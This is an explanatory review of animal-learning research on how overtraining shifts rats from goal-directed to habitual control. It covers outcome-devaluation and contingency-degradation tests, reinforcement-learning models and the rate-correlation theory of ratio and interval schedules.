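# Overtraining and the shift from goal-directed to habitual control

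## What a habit is and how devaluing the reward tests for it

In the psychology of learning, a habit is a response that a stimulus or context triggers, regardless of what the outcome is now worth. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action produces and currently wanting it. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants some, or because the sight of the lever triggers the pressing, and counting presses can't distinguish the two. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have distinguished them by making the food worthless after training and watching whether the rat still presses. Rats with a moderate amount of training usually press less. In some classic experiments, rats that had gone through overtraining (training continued well past the point at which they had learned the response) kept pressing. Psychologists still argue about when practice turns an action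 into a habit, and much of the argument is about what the test can detect.

### Two accounts of a lever press

Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, trace the distinction to an old dispute about what animals learn from reward. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, so the rat acquires a tendency to press in this box but no record of what pressing brings. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn something more like a map, which includes the outcome of each action. If Tolman is right, pressing should fall when the rat no longer wants the food or when pressing no longer brings it, whereas on Thorndike's account neither change should matter until the rat has pressed again and experienced the new consequences.

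According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and its outcome must be desirable at the moment of choice. A rat has no such reason to press a lever if it hasn't learned that pressing produces food, or if it has just eaten its fill.

The stimulus-response definition of habit is narrower than the everyday one and those used in some neighbouring fields. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that health psychologists often ask people how automatic a behaviour feels, while researchers on skill measure how fast people carry it out. Neither measure gives a clear threshold at which an action becomes a habit. The stimulus-response definition does, but it leaves out much of what people mean by the word. Habits in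 this narrower sense can still be sensible responses to the immediate surroundings. Someone who has moved house and absent-mindedly drives to the old address is going to the wrong place, but still turns left at the correct junction on the way. The response is tied closely to local cues, and it became a habit because it used to work.

### The devaluation procedure

An outcome-devaluation experiment has three phases. First, the experimenters train the animal to perform an action, such as pressing a lever, for a reward. Then they make the reward worthless, usually with the lever absent so the animal cannot learn anything new about pressing. Finally, they bring back the lever and count presses in an extinction test, during which they give no rewards.

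There are three common ways to carry out the middle phase. One is to let the animal eat the food until it is sated. In the rat experiments in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, each rat first learned one action for grain pellets and another for sucrose pellets. It then spent an hour in a feeding cage with 15 grams of one type and went straight into a ten-minute extinction test with both actions available. A second test followed with the other food devalued, so every rat served as its own comparison. Another way is to pair the food with illness, generally by injecting lithium chloride after the animal has eaten, and to repeat the pairing until the animal avoids the food. Because a food aversion is hard to undo, these experiments usually compare separate groups.

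With people, an instruction can devalue the reward. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, participants played a game in which they collected different types of coin that added money to a bonus. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one type was full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing. Each choice still cost one cent, so participants who kept choosing in the condition that led to those coins lost money.

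An experiment that tested rats both with and without rewards shows why rewards are withheld at test. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, a lever press and a chain pull, for a sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride straight after drinking the sugar, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sugar. In the extinction test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action, the one closest to the sugar, less often than the other rats, but performed the first action just as often. In a later session with the sugar restored, both groups began at similar rates, and then the rats with the aversion quickly cut down on both actions. If the experimenters had run only the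 rewarded session, the first action would have looked sensitive to the sugar's value from the start. But the rats may have been learning during the session that the sequence now produced something nasty, which even a pure stimulus-response animal can learn.

During an extinction test, pressing declines because it no longer produces the reward. The gap between valued and devalued responding therefore tends to be widest early on and to shrink as the test continues. Watson and colleagues warn that the choice of time window can thus affect whether the result is interpreted as a habit. They recommend plotting valued and devalued responding over the whole test.

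### The control food, and the first clear result

Devaluing a food can also affect an animal in other ways. A rat that has eaten for an hour is less hungry overall, and a rat that has been ill may be sluggish or wary of the place where it ate. Any of these effects could reduce lever pressing even if the rat doesn't know what the lever produces. The experimenter therefore needs a comparison in which the same things happen to the animal but the food earned by pressing keeps its value. In a 2026 mouse study, *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, the animals had an hour with the pellets they had worked for on one day and an hour with their ordinary grain on the other, so they were full both times but had filled up on the earned food only once.

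Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, built this comparison into the training. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food free, whether or not they pressed. In the first experiment the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in the second the foods alternated strictly within each session. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free one. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less in the extinction test than the control group.

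The design leaves few other explanations. Both groups had learned to avoid a food they knew from training, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the box should have slowed both. A weaker aversion in the control group could still have produced the difference, but Adams and Dickinson found the two aversions to be of comparable strength in later tests in which the rats reacquired the response. The remaining difference was whether the food the rats avoided was the one they had earned by pressing the lever. The rats must therefore have stored some connection between pressing and that particular food, which Thorndike's account says they do not.

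### Putting a number on it

The following invented figures are presses per minute in an extinction test, for a food the animal still values and for a food it no longer values.

| Animal | Valued food (V) | Devalued food (D) | V − D | (V − D) / (V + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Habitual | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Mixed, fast presser | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0.33 |

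Human studies usually measure devaluation sensitivity as the difference V − D, but this score also depends on how much an animal presses overall. In the last row, the fast presser halves its rate for the devalued food, just as the slower mixed animal does, yet its difference of 12 is larger than the goal-directed animal's. Watson and colleagues advise normalising the score to correct for this. Dividing by total presses is one simple way to do so. Researchers in many rat experiments instead express each rate as a percentage of the rate in training.

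A score of 0.33 is harder to interpret than a score near either end. Goal-directed and habitual control might both contribute steadily to every press, or the animal might switch quickly between the two and produce the same total. Averaging over a group adds another ambiguity. If half the rats are like the first row and half like the second, the group means are 12 and 7, which suggest mild sensitivity in every rat even though no individual rat shows that pattern. Illness experiments with separate groups cannot resolve this, because each rat supplies only one of the two numbers.

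### Contingency degradation

The second standard test leaves the food as good as ever and changes whether pressing is what brings it. The usual measure of the link is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats worked on two levers, each with its own type of pellet. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods, and the first press in any period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. To degrade the link between one lever and its pellet, they also delivered that pellet with the same 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press. ΔP for that lever fell from 0.05 to 0, so pressing it no longer made a pellet more likely. The rats received the same free pellets while working on the other lever, but pressing that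 lever still earned them a different type. Free food could distract a rat on either lever, so a rat that slows down more on the first lever than on the second is therefore responding to the change in the link between pressing and its pellet.

A harsher version makes reward more likely without a response than with one. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people with a reward probability of 0.6 after a response and 0 without one, then raised the probability without a response to 0.9. This changed ΔP from 0.6 to −0.3. Their score divides the response rate at the end of training by the sum of that rate and the rate at test. Someone who keeps responding at the same rate scores 0.5, and someone who drops from 20 responses a minute to 5 scores 0.8.

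The two tests don't always agree. The review *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* describes rats with damage to the insular cortex that no longer adjusted to devaluation but still adjusted to a degraded contingency. This may be partly because the tests require different things. In a devaluation test, the animal has to combine two things it already knows. In a degradation test, rewards keep arriving and the animal has to notice that the rule has changed, so an animal that is slow to learn this could appear habitual.

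### What continued pressing leaves open

If devaluing the reward selectively reduces pressing in extinction, compared with a proper control, that is good evidence that the animal is using what it knows about the outcome. Continued pressing is weaker evidence for a habit, because it relies on finding no difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. The animal may also keep pressing because it never learned which action earns which food, because it is confused, or because it is trying out its options once rewards stop. Watson and colleagues make the general point that behaviour that is not goal-directed need not be habitual.

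The devaluation itself may have failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that experimenters have to check whether it worked for each individual. Even if a group of people likes a snack less on average after eating a lot of it, some members may like it as much as before. They will keep working for it deliberately, and the experimenter will wrongly count them as habitual. Rat researchers often check this with a consumption test at the end, offering the food freely and measuring how much the animal eats.

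Even that check can miss something. In a second experiment Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill after the sugar and then let half of them taste it again before the extinction test. Those rats performed the first action of the sequence less than the rats that had tasted only water. Drummond and Niv take a first action that survives devaluation, in a similar experiment with satiety, as a sign of habitual control. The tasting result counts against reading it that way here. The rats had no new experience of the action's consequences, only of the sugar, and the action still fell, so it must have depended on what the sugar was worth to them. They had apparently needed to find out first-hand that it was now disgusting. (Other experiments, by Robert Rescorla, found a devaluation effect without any second taste, so the requirement is not universal.)

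Other motives can also keep people responding. People in a satiety experiment know they won't have to eat the food they win right away. They may be saving it for later, or pressing because they would otherwise have nothing to do.

Different tests can give different results after the same kind of training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats trained for eight weeks with grain pellets still responded less after eating their fill. But rats trained with the same pellets were insensitive to devaluation by illness and to contingency degradation. The study suggests that feeding before the test biased the animals' motivation, in which case a satiety test alone would have failed to detect a habit.

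### Model-based and model-free control

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) recast the two kinds of control in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from reward. Much of the later literature uses its vocabulary.

A model-based controller chooses by simulating the consequences of its actions. Using a model of which outcome each action produces, it predicts that pressing the lever will deliver a pellet and calculates the value of pressing from the pellet's current value. If the pellet is now worth nothing, the controller assigns no value to pressing, even without any new experience of the lever. The drawback is that the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of steps the controller has to look ahead.

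A model-free controller skips the simulation. It stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it after each attempt by some fraction of the prediction error, the gap between the reward it received and the reward it expected. In the simplest case, with a stored value Q, a reward r and a learning rate α, the update is:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Suppose α is 0.1, Q starts at 0, and every press earns a pellet worth 1. After twenty presses, Q is about 0.88. The animal then falls ill after eating pellets in another cage. Because it has not pressed, there is no prediction error for pressing, and Q is still 0.88 when the lever returns. The first unrewarded press in the extinction test lowers Q to 0.79, as it would for an animal whose pellets are still good, so the two animals press alike and the devaluation score is zero. If the test delivered the sickening pellets,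 with a value of −1, the first press would lower Q to 0.69. The animal with the aversion would soon press less than the other, and a controller with no knowledge of outcomes would appear goal-directed.

In fuller versions, the stored number is the sum of all the rewards expected from that point on. The controller cannot subtract the part that came from the pellets, because it stored only the total. Researchers call such numbers cached values. A controller that always takes the action with the highest cached value follows a cached policy, a stored mapping from situations to actions that it uses without working out consequences at the time of choice.

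Researchers commonly model habits using cached values, but whether this model fits is disputed. A model-free controller, which relies on cached values, still ranks actions by how much reward they have brought, whereas a stimulus-response link in Thorndike's sense contains no value. Watson and colleagues report the objection that model-free choice is therefore closer to goal-directed behaviour than to habit. A devaluation test in extinction cannot distinguish model-free control from a stimulus-response habit, since an animal using either would keep pressing the lever.

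## What extended training does to rats' sensitivity to reward value

The claim that practice turns an action into a habit rests largely on an experiment that Christopher Adams published in 1982. Adams trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, one per press, and stopped after 100 rewarded presses for some rats and 500 for others. He then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the pellets by pairing the pellets with lithium chloride, and counted lever presses in an extinction test. The aversion reduced pressing relative to controls in the rats with 100 rewarded presses, but made no detectable difference in those with 500.

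One explanation is that each rewarded press slightly strengthens a stimulus-response link, until the link controls pressing in place of the rat's knowledge of the outcome. If 500 rewarded presses are enough, a rat that earns 50 pellets a day reaches that point in ten days, and many laboratories train their rats for much longer. The effect should therefore be easy to find, but later experimenters have often found that their rats were still sensitive to the food's value.

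Adams's two groups differed in their experience with the pellets as well as in their practice at pressing, and that experience turns out to matter. The rats with 500 rewarded presses had eaten five times as many pellets as the other group, all of them while hungry.

### Overtraining and a change in hunger

Anthony Dickinson, who had worked with Adams on the 1981 experiments, returned to the question with colleagues in 1995. This time they devalued the pellets by changing how hungry the rats were. A rat that learned to press while hungry will press just as much in extinction when it is no longer hungry, unless it has already eaten the pellets in that state. It apparently has to learn by eating them that they are worth less on a full stomach. Psychologists call this incentive learning, and it resembles the case in the previous section of rats that had to taste a sickening sugar solution again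 before they changed their behaviour.

In the first of three experiments, some rats ate pellets while not hungry, between the end of training and the extinction test. As expected, those with less training pressed less if they were also not hungry at the test. Those with more extended training pressed about as much whether or not they were hungry. So far this looks like Adams's result, with hunger in place of illness.

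Practice at pressing the lever and experience of eating the pellets while hungry normally increase together. The second experiment separated them and showed that the rats' resistance to changes in reward value came from the eating. In the third experiment, overtrained rats ate more of the pellets while not hungry, and this time they pressed less.

These findings are hard to explain as a pure stimulus-response habit, which a few more meals of the food shouldn't change. A better explanation is that the overtrained rats were acting on an outdated value. They had a great deal of evidence that the pellets were good and very little to the contrary, so they needed more evidence to change their estimate. Some habit may also have formed, since the third experiment shows only that the food's value still had some influence on pressing.

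This explanation doesn't apply easily to Adams's rats, because illness is a more drastic change than a full stomach, and rats with a strong aversion refuse the pellets outright. But it means that long training can keep a rat pressing in at least two ways, only one of which is habit.

Extended training can have a similar effect even when the animal doesn't have to do anything to earn the reward. González and de Brugada (2026) studied Pavlovian learning, in which one stimulus comes to predict another. After devaluation, the group with minimal training responded less, while the group with extended training kept responding. González and de Brugada treat this as a possible Pavlovian habit, but whatever it is called, practice at a rewarded action can't be the cause.

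### Rats that stayed sensitive

Three years after Adams's paper, Colwill and Rescorla (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Their rats learned two responses, each of which earned a different food, in separate sessions on interval schedules, which reward the first response after a set or average time has passed. Even after extensive training, devaluing a food reduced the response that had earned it. In a 1988 paper, they argued that the association between a response and its reward plays a larger part as training continues, whereas Adams's account implies that it should play a smaller one.

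The disagreement may arise because Adams's rats had one response and one food, while Colwill and Rescorla's had two of each. Training with more than one response and outcome seems to protect goal-directed control, and the theory of reward schedules offers a possible explanation. But this protection sometimes fails. In *Duration-specific effects of outcome devaluation in temporal control*, rats learned to press one lever after a two-second signal and another after an eight-second signal, with grain for one and sucrose for the other. Overtraining still made them less sensitive to devaluation, although the drop in their responding also depended on which signal they had heard.

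Eric Garr and colleagues challenged Adams more directly in 2021, when they tested whether goal-directed control gets stronger with training. Their rats worked on ratio schedules, which reward a set number of presses or a number that varies around an average. Early in training, the two schedules differed in how closely food followed each press, but rats on both were equally sensitive to devaluation, and their sensitivity appeared to grow over time. The experimenters then gave other rats extended training with a reward for every press, as Adams had done. These rats were sensitive to devaluation by both satiety and illness.

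*Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports a similar result. Ten rats earned a sugar solution for every fifth press on a lever that was always available. They pressed less after drinking their fill of the solution when tested after 5, 22 and 43 sessions, with no sign that the effect changed across the three tests. However, the same rats took all three tests, and each test began with the rats drinking the solution until they no longer wanted it, which is the kind of experience that made Dickinson's overtrained rats sensitive again. Rats first given a satiety test after 43 sessions might have behaved differently.

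That objection doesn't apply to an experiment by Eric Thrailkill and colleagues, described in the review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. They used illness to devalue the reward, and the rats had only one response and one type of pellet. Rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, on an interval schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds. They soon pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute outside it, so the tone looked like an ideal trigger for a habit. After 4, 22 or 66 training sessions, the experimenters paired the pellets with lithium chloride injections. Control rats received the pellets and injections on separate days. At every length of training, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls.

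In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023) cite four papers as evidence that extended training on ratio schedules makes responding insensitive to devaluation, and four as evidence that it does not. Adams is an author of two of the first four papers, and Colwill is an author of three of the second four. There appears to be no meta-analysis of the rodent experiments that would weigh their results by size and quality. Counting papers is a poor substitute because it gives small experiments that may have missed an effect the same weight as large ones.

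### Sequences that become automatic but not habitual

Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, tested whether an action that has become automatic (fast and uniform) is also insensitive to its outcome. They put rats in a box with two levers and rewarded them only for pressing the left lever and then the right. Any other pair of presses led to a five-second wait. One group trained for 20 daily sessions and the other for 60. Rats could earn at most 50 pellets a session, so the groups could earn up to 1,000 and 3,000 pellets respectively, compared with 500 in Adams's experiment. The long-training group started 40 days earlier so that both groups finished on the same day.

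To measure how repetitive the rats had become, Garr and Delamater used normalised entropy:

$$U = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a rat's sequences that were of type $i$, and $n$ is 4, since two presses on two levers can make four different sequences. Scores range from 0, for a rat that only ever performs one sequence, to 1, for a rat that presses at random. As expected with more practice, by the end of training the 60-session rats had lower scores than the 20-session rats, made more correct sequences per minute, and varied less in how long they took to begin one.

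In satiety tests, both groups performed the correct sequence less often when full of the pellets that sequence had earned than when full of another type. Devaluation did not change how often they performed the other three sequences. The rats trained for 60 sessions were more practised and more stereotyped, but their behaviour still depended on the value of the food.

After devaluation, the 20-session rats took longer to make the first press but then finished at the normal speed. The 60-session rats showed no reliable delay in starting but were slower to go from the first press to the second. The 60-session result fits poorly with a theory by Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine, in which an animal decides whether to start a practised sequence by thinking about its outcome and then completes the sequence automatically. The theory predicts a delay before the first press rather than between the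 first and second.

Garr and Delamater concluded that goal-directed control had moved from the start of the sequence to its end. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence that overall performance stayed sensitive to reward value. They found a reliable delay in one group but not in the other, and their statistical method doesn't directly test whether the delays differed. A group can miss statistical significance while showing nearly the same effect. Still, an experimenter who timed only the first press could have called the 60-session rats habitual, while one who counted sequences would have called them goal-directed.

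### Insensitivity at the start of training

An experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2017 tested rats' sensitivity to reward value from nearly the start of training. Groups of 10 or 11 rats worked for pellets on an interval schedule with an average wait of 60 seconds, and took a satiety test after 2, 8 or 16 daily sessions. The 16-session group then trained for another 15 days and took the test again after session 31. The rats were insensitive to devaluation after 2 and 8 sessions, sensitive after 16, and insensitive again after 31. Most accounts of overtraining assume instead that rats begin as goal-directed and become less so later.

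A further test suggests that early insensitivity differs from late insensitivity. The experimenters offered each rat the lever it had been trained on alongside one that had never delivered a reward. After two sessions, the rats didn't reliably prefer the trained lever, but after 31 they pressed it almost exclusively, and in bursts. The rats tested after two sessions seem to have been exploring, or not to have learned yet which lever did what. The devaluation test alone would have made their behavior look habitual when they had hardly learned the task.

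The results at both ends of this curve are uncertain. The groups differed in how much they pressed when the pellets still had their value, but not in how much they pressed after devaluation. The rats with little training pressed slowly in both conditions, so devaluation had less room to reduce their pressing. At the other end, the result after 31 sessions comes from ten rats that had already been through the same test. The measured effect was still 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 after 16 sessions, and with so few animals it is hard to tell a weakened effect from a missing one.

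Early insensitivity isn't universal either. Mice in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) pressed less for a devalued flavour of liquid food after limited training. The 2017 experimenters wondered whether their albino strain was slow to learn.

### What else changes when training gets longer

A rat that trains for longer makes more presses, earns more rewards, spends more days in the box and eats more of the food while hungry. It usually presses faster as well. Any of these differences could affect the devaluation test, and they all change together in an ordinary comparison of short and long training.

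Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, separated the rate of reward from the number of rewards. Their rats worked on two levers, one at a time, for two different foods. All the rats trained for the same number of days, with 15 sessions each. In the first two experiments, some rats worked on a rich schedule, with a reward available every 15 seconds on average. The others moved within a few days to a lean schedule, with an average wait of 90 seconds. By changing how long each lever stayed available, the experimenters could give rats on either schedule many or few rewards.

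| Experiment | Average wait for a reward | Time per lever period | Total rewards | Sensitive to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 s | 5 min | 1,400 | No |
| 1 | 90 s | 5 min | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 s | 1 min | 470 | Yes |
| 2 | 90 s | 24 min | 1,400 | Yes |

Only the rats that earned many rewards at a high rate became insensitive to reward value. The rats in the last row stayed sensitive, even though they earned as many rewards as the insensitive group over far more time, and must have made several times as many presses unless they pressed very slowly. If repeating a response in the same place were enough to make it a habit, they should have been the most habitual rats in the study.

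In the third experiment, each rat worked on both schedules for the same food and earned 235 rewards on the rich lever and 700 on the lean one. Pressing fell after devaluation on both levers, and the gap between rats with and without the aversion was larger on the rich lever, where they had earned fewer rewards. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign that the amount of training matters more than the rate of reward in making a response resist devaluation. But the rats with the aversion also kept up more of their pressing on the rich lever. The experimenters suggest that frequent rewards strengthen both goal-directed and habitual control, though they call the idea speculative. A more mundane possibility is that rats in extinction persist longer on a lever that used to deliver food often, regardless of how much they value the food, and that more pressing overall allows a bigger gap.

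The experiments were small, with 12 male rats in each group. In the first, the difference in sensitivity between the two schedules was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09), so the "No" in the table rests on the absence of an effect in one group. A further test confirmed that the illness treatment had worked in the insensitive rats. When the levers delivered food again, these rats pressed less for the food that had made them ill.

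The study also fits poorly with earlier work on interval schedules, which its authors discuss. In that work, moderately trained rats were sensitive to reward value if rewards came every 15 seconds on average, but not if they came every 45 seconds. With more training, the rats rewarded every 45 seconds became sensitive too. This is the opposite of the effect Adams reported, perhaps because rats that seldom get a reward need longer to learn that their pressing produces it.

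Hunger and the order of testing add further noise. Chevée and colleagues taught mice to press, then trained them for a week on ratio or interval schedules, varying how much food they got each day. Every mouse then had two ten-minute extinction tests on consecutive days, one after unlimited access to the sugar it had worked for and one after ordinary chow. Pressing depended mainly on the order of the tests. The mice pressed less on the second day whichever food they had just eaten, and the drop was larger in the hungrier mice. Half the mice had each order, so the drop didn't create a false devaluation effect on average, but it could easily do so for a single animal. An experimenter who always tested in the same order would mistake extinction for goal-directed control.

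More training makes a rat's behaviour faster, more selective and more uniform. It can increase or reduce sensitivity to devaluation, depending on what the rat is learning and how the rewards arrive. Habits do not take over after a fixed number of presses or sessions, since 500 rewarded presses were enough in Adams's experiment but 66 sessions were not enough in Thrailkill's. A rat that is insensitive after long training has not necessarily forgotten what the lever produces, because damage to particular brain areas can make an overtrained rat sensitive again. Long training seems to give a habit the opportunity to form, but whether one forms depends a good deal on the schedule of rewards.

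## Ratio and interval schedules and the rate-correlation theory

A fruit picker paid by the basket works on a ratio schedule, so picking twice as fast earns twice as much. Someone expecting a letter is on an interval schedule. Once the letter has arrived, the next trip to the mailbox collects it. Checking every five minutes gets the letter sooner but doesn't bring more letters.

Experimenters often use random versions of both schedules. On a random ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing a pellet, as on a slot machine. On a random interval schedule, a computer makes a pellet available with a fixed probability each second, and the next press delivers it. If the probability is 1 in 60, a pellet takes an average of 60 seconds to become available.

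In 1983 Anthony Dickinson, D. J. Nicholas and Christopher Adams tested whether ratio and interval schedules differ in how readily they produce habits. Rats press faster on ratio schedules, which makes the two hard to compare. If both groups get the same number of pellets per minute, each press is less likely to be rewarded on the ratio schedule, but if that probability is equal, the ratio rats get more pellets per minute. The experimenters therefore matched the groups on the probability of reward per press in one comparison and on the rate of reward in another. They did this by yoking, in which the rewards one rat earns determine the rewards available to another. In both comparisons, after the rats acquired an aversion to the food, the ratio-trained rats pressed less in extinction and the interval-trained rats did not.

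### What pressing faster brings

Dickinson's 1985 explanation was that the two groups had learned different things about pressing. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses faster gets more food and one that presses more slowly gets less. On an interval schedule, the rate of pressing hardly affects the amount of food, so the rat has little evidence that food depends on pressing.

A feedback function makes this precise by giving the rate of reward that each rate of responding produces. For a ratio schedule it is

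$$R = nB$$

where $R$ is rewards per minute, $B$ is presses per minute, and $n$ is the average number of rewards per press. For an interval schedule a common approximation is

$$R = \frac{B}{tB + a}$$

where $t$ is the average scheduled wait in minutes and $a$ is a constant that depends on how the animal spaces its presses. The average time between rewards has two parts: $t$ minutes until a reward becomes available, and then $a/B$ minutes until the animal next presses. Dividing 1 by the total gives the formula. If presses come at random moments, $a$ is 1. It is larger for an animal that presses in bursts, because a reward often has to wait for a long pause to end.

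If a rat doubles its pressing from 20 to 40 a minute on a ratio schedule with $n = 1/20$, its rewards double from 1 to 2 a minute. On an interval schedule with $t = 1$ and $a = 1$, they rise only from about 0.95 to 0.98. The interval function is nearly flat only at the rates a trained rat reaches. Going from one press a minute to two would increase rewards by a third, so a rat that presses rarely could still learn that its rewards depend on how often it presses.

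Rats produce curves of these shapes in experiments. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* compared a ratio schedule of one reward per 20 presses with a 60-second random interval schedule. Some sessions included punishment, which reduced pressing and so gave a wide range of rates to plot. A straight line fitted the ratio data well, while the interval data followed a curve that levelled off. Punishment on the interval schedule reduced pressing much more than the number of rewards.

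### The Pérez and Dickinson model

A rat has access only to its recent experience of pressing and eating, not to the feedback function itself. *A theory of actions and habits* (Pérez and Dickinson, 2020) turned Dickinson's idea into a model of what the rat could work out from that experience.

The model gives the rat a short memory divided into equal samples of time. For each sample, the memory holds the number of presses and the number of rewards. The goal-directed system computes the correlation between the two sets of numbers, $r$, and multiplies it by the current value of the outcome, $I$. A second system holds a habit strength, $h$, which changes with prediction errors. A reward straight after a press raises $h$ by a fraction of the difference between $h$ and its maximum, and an unrewarded press lowers it, by a smaller fraction. This system stores nothing about what the reward was. The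 rat's tendency to press is the sum of the two:

$$\text{response strength} = rI + h$$

The following invented numbers show how the correlation behaves over four successive samples.

| Situation | Presses per sample | Rewards per sample | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio schedule, uneven pressing | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Interval schedule, uneven pressing | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
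| Ratio schedule, steady pressing | 30, 30, 31, 30 | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0 |

The first two rows show the effect of the schedule. On the interval schedule, reward rate depends little on press rate, so $r$ stays low even when the rat's pace varies. Habit strength still grows because each pellet arrives immediately after a press.

The third row gives the overtraining effect. The feedback function is the same as in the first row, but a practised rat presses at a steady pace, so it no longer experiences how slowing down would reduce its food. For example, if $r$ is 0.8 and $h$ is 0.2 early in training, with $I$ at 1, response strength is 1.0, and making the food worthless ($I$ = 0) cuts it to 0.2. If $r$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 0.8 much later, response strength is still about the same, at 0.9, but devaluation cuts it only to 0.8.

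In this model, responding drops by $rI$ after devaluation, whatever the size of the habit $h$. The drop shrinks only because the correlation has fallen, not because a growing habit weakens goal-directed control. In the uncertainty-based account of Daw, Niv and Dayan, by contrast, the more reliable of two controllers governs the choice.

Adams's original experiment is hard to reconcile with this derivation. His rats earned a pellet for every press, so the number of rewards in a sample equals the number of presses, and the correlation is 1 as long as pressing varies at all. The theory can explain why 500 rewarded presses removed the devaluation effect only if the rats pressed almost perfectly evenly or there was some other source of error in their memory. The rats that Garr and colleagues trained at length on the same schedule in 2021 remained sensitive to devaluation, as expected from a correlation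 of 1.

When no rewards arrive in extinction, every sample contains zero rewards, and a correlation with a quantity that never varies is undefined. The model therefore assumes that $r$ keeps its last value rather than falling to zero. Pressing declines because unrewarded presses reduce $h$, while any goal-directed strength remains. This fits Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s, in which extinguished responses kept their connection to the particular food they had earned. Without the assumption, goal-directed control would disappear a few minutes after the food stopped, and the standard devaluation test would make little sense on this theory.

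The model also explains why animals respond to contingency degradation. Free pellets put rewards into samples that contain few presses, which lowers $r$. Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, describe a recent experiment by Crimmins and colleagues in which rats moved a single lever in two directions for two different rewards. The experimenters made one reward as likely without its action as with it. The rats performed that action less, and the other action was more sensitive to reward devaluation. The shared lever matters because it stops the rats from associating each food with a different piece of equipment.

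### A choice between two levers

The theory's most distinctive success involves rats that had two levers available at once. In 2010, Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson trained these rats at length, with each lever delivering a different food on its own 60-second random interval schedule. Other rats had one lever and received the second food free. Both the interval schedule and the overtraining should have favoured a habit. The one-lever rats were indeed insensitive to devaluation, but the two-lever rats were still goal-directed. Both groups ate both foods, so variety in the diet doesn't explain the difference.

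This happens because a rat can't press both levers at the same time. While it works on the left lever, its memory for the right lever fills with samples that contain no presses and no rewards. When it switches to the right lever, the new samples contain many presses and, often, a pellet that became available while it was away. Its record for the right lever might be 0, 20, 0, 20 presses and 0, 1, 0, 1 rewards, which are perfectly correlated. Switching keeps the rat's pressing on each lever uneven, however practised it gets.

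This less clearly explains why training with two responses protects goal-directed control more generally. Colwill and Rescorla's rats learned their two responses in separate sessions, so a short memory would rarely hold samples from both. Yet the rats stayed sensitive to outcome devaluation after extensive training.

Hu and colleagues also trained rats with two levers, but the rats could not choose when to switch. If rats stay goal-directed because their memory mixes periods on and off a lever, short lever periods should help and long ones should not. But the rats with 24-minute periods stayed sensitive to devaluation, and the only insensitive group had five-minute periods. The correlation produced by switching can't account for that pattern.

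### Rats that did not follow the correlation

Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, tested the theory's central variable by arranging interval schedules so that some rats experienced a stronger correlation between pressing and reward than others. Regardless of the correlation, rats were sensitive to devaluation when rewards were frequent and insensitive when rewards were scarcer.

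The effect of further training fit the theory even less well. As the previous section described, rats on an interval schedule with an average wait of 45 seconds were insensitive after moderate training and became sensitive later. The theory predicts the opposite, because more practice should make pressing steadier, which would reduce the correlation and strengthen the habit.

One possible defence of the theory is that the correlation the experimenters calculated differed from the one the rats experienced. The value of $r$ depends on how long each time sample is and how many samples the memory holds, and nobody has measured either in a rat. Presses and pellets that look unrelated over ten-second samples may look related over a minute. This defence is reasonable, but if researchers can assume whatever memory length fits each result, the theory predicts much less than it seems to.

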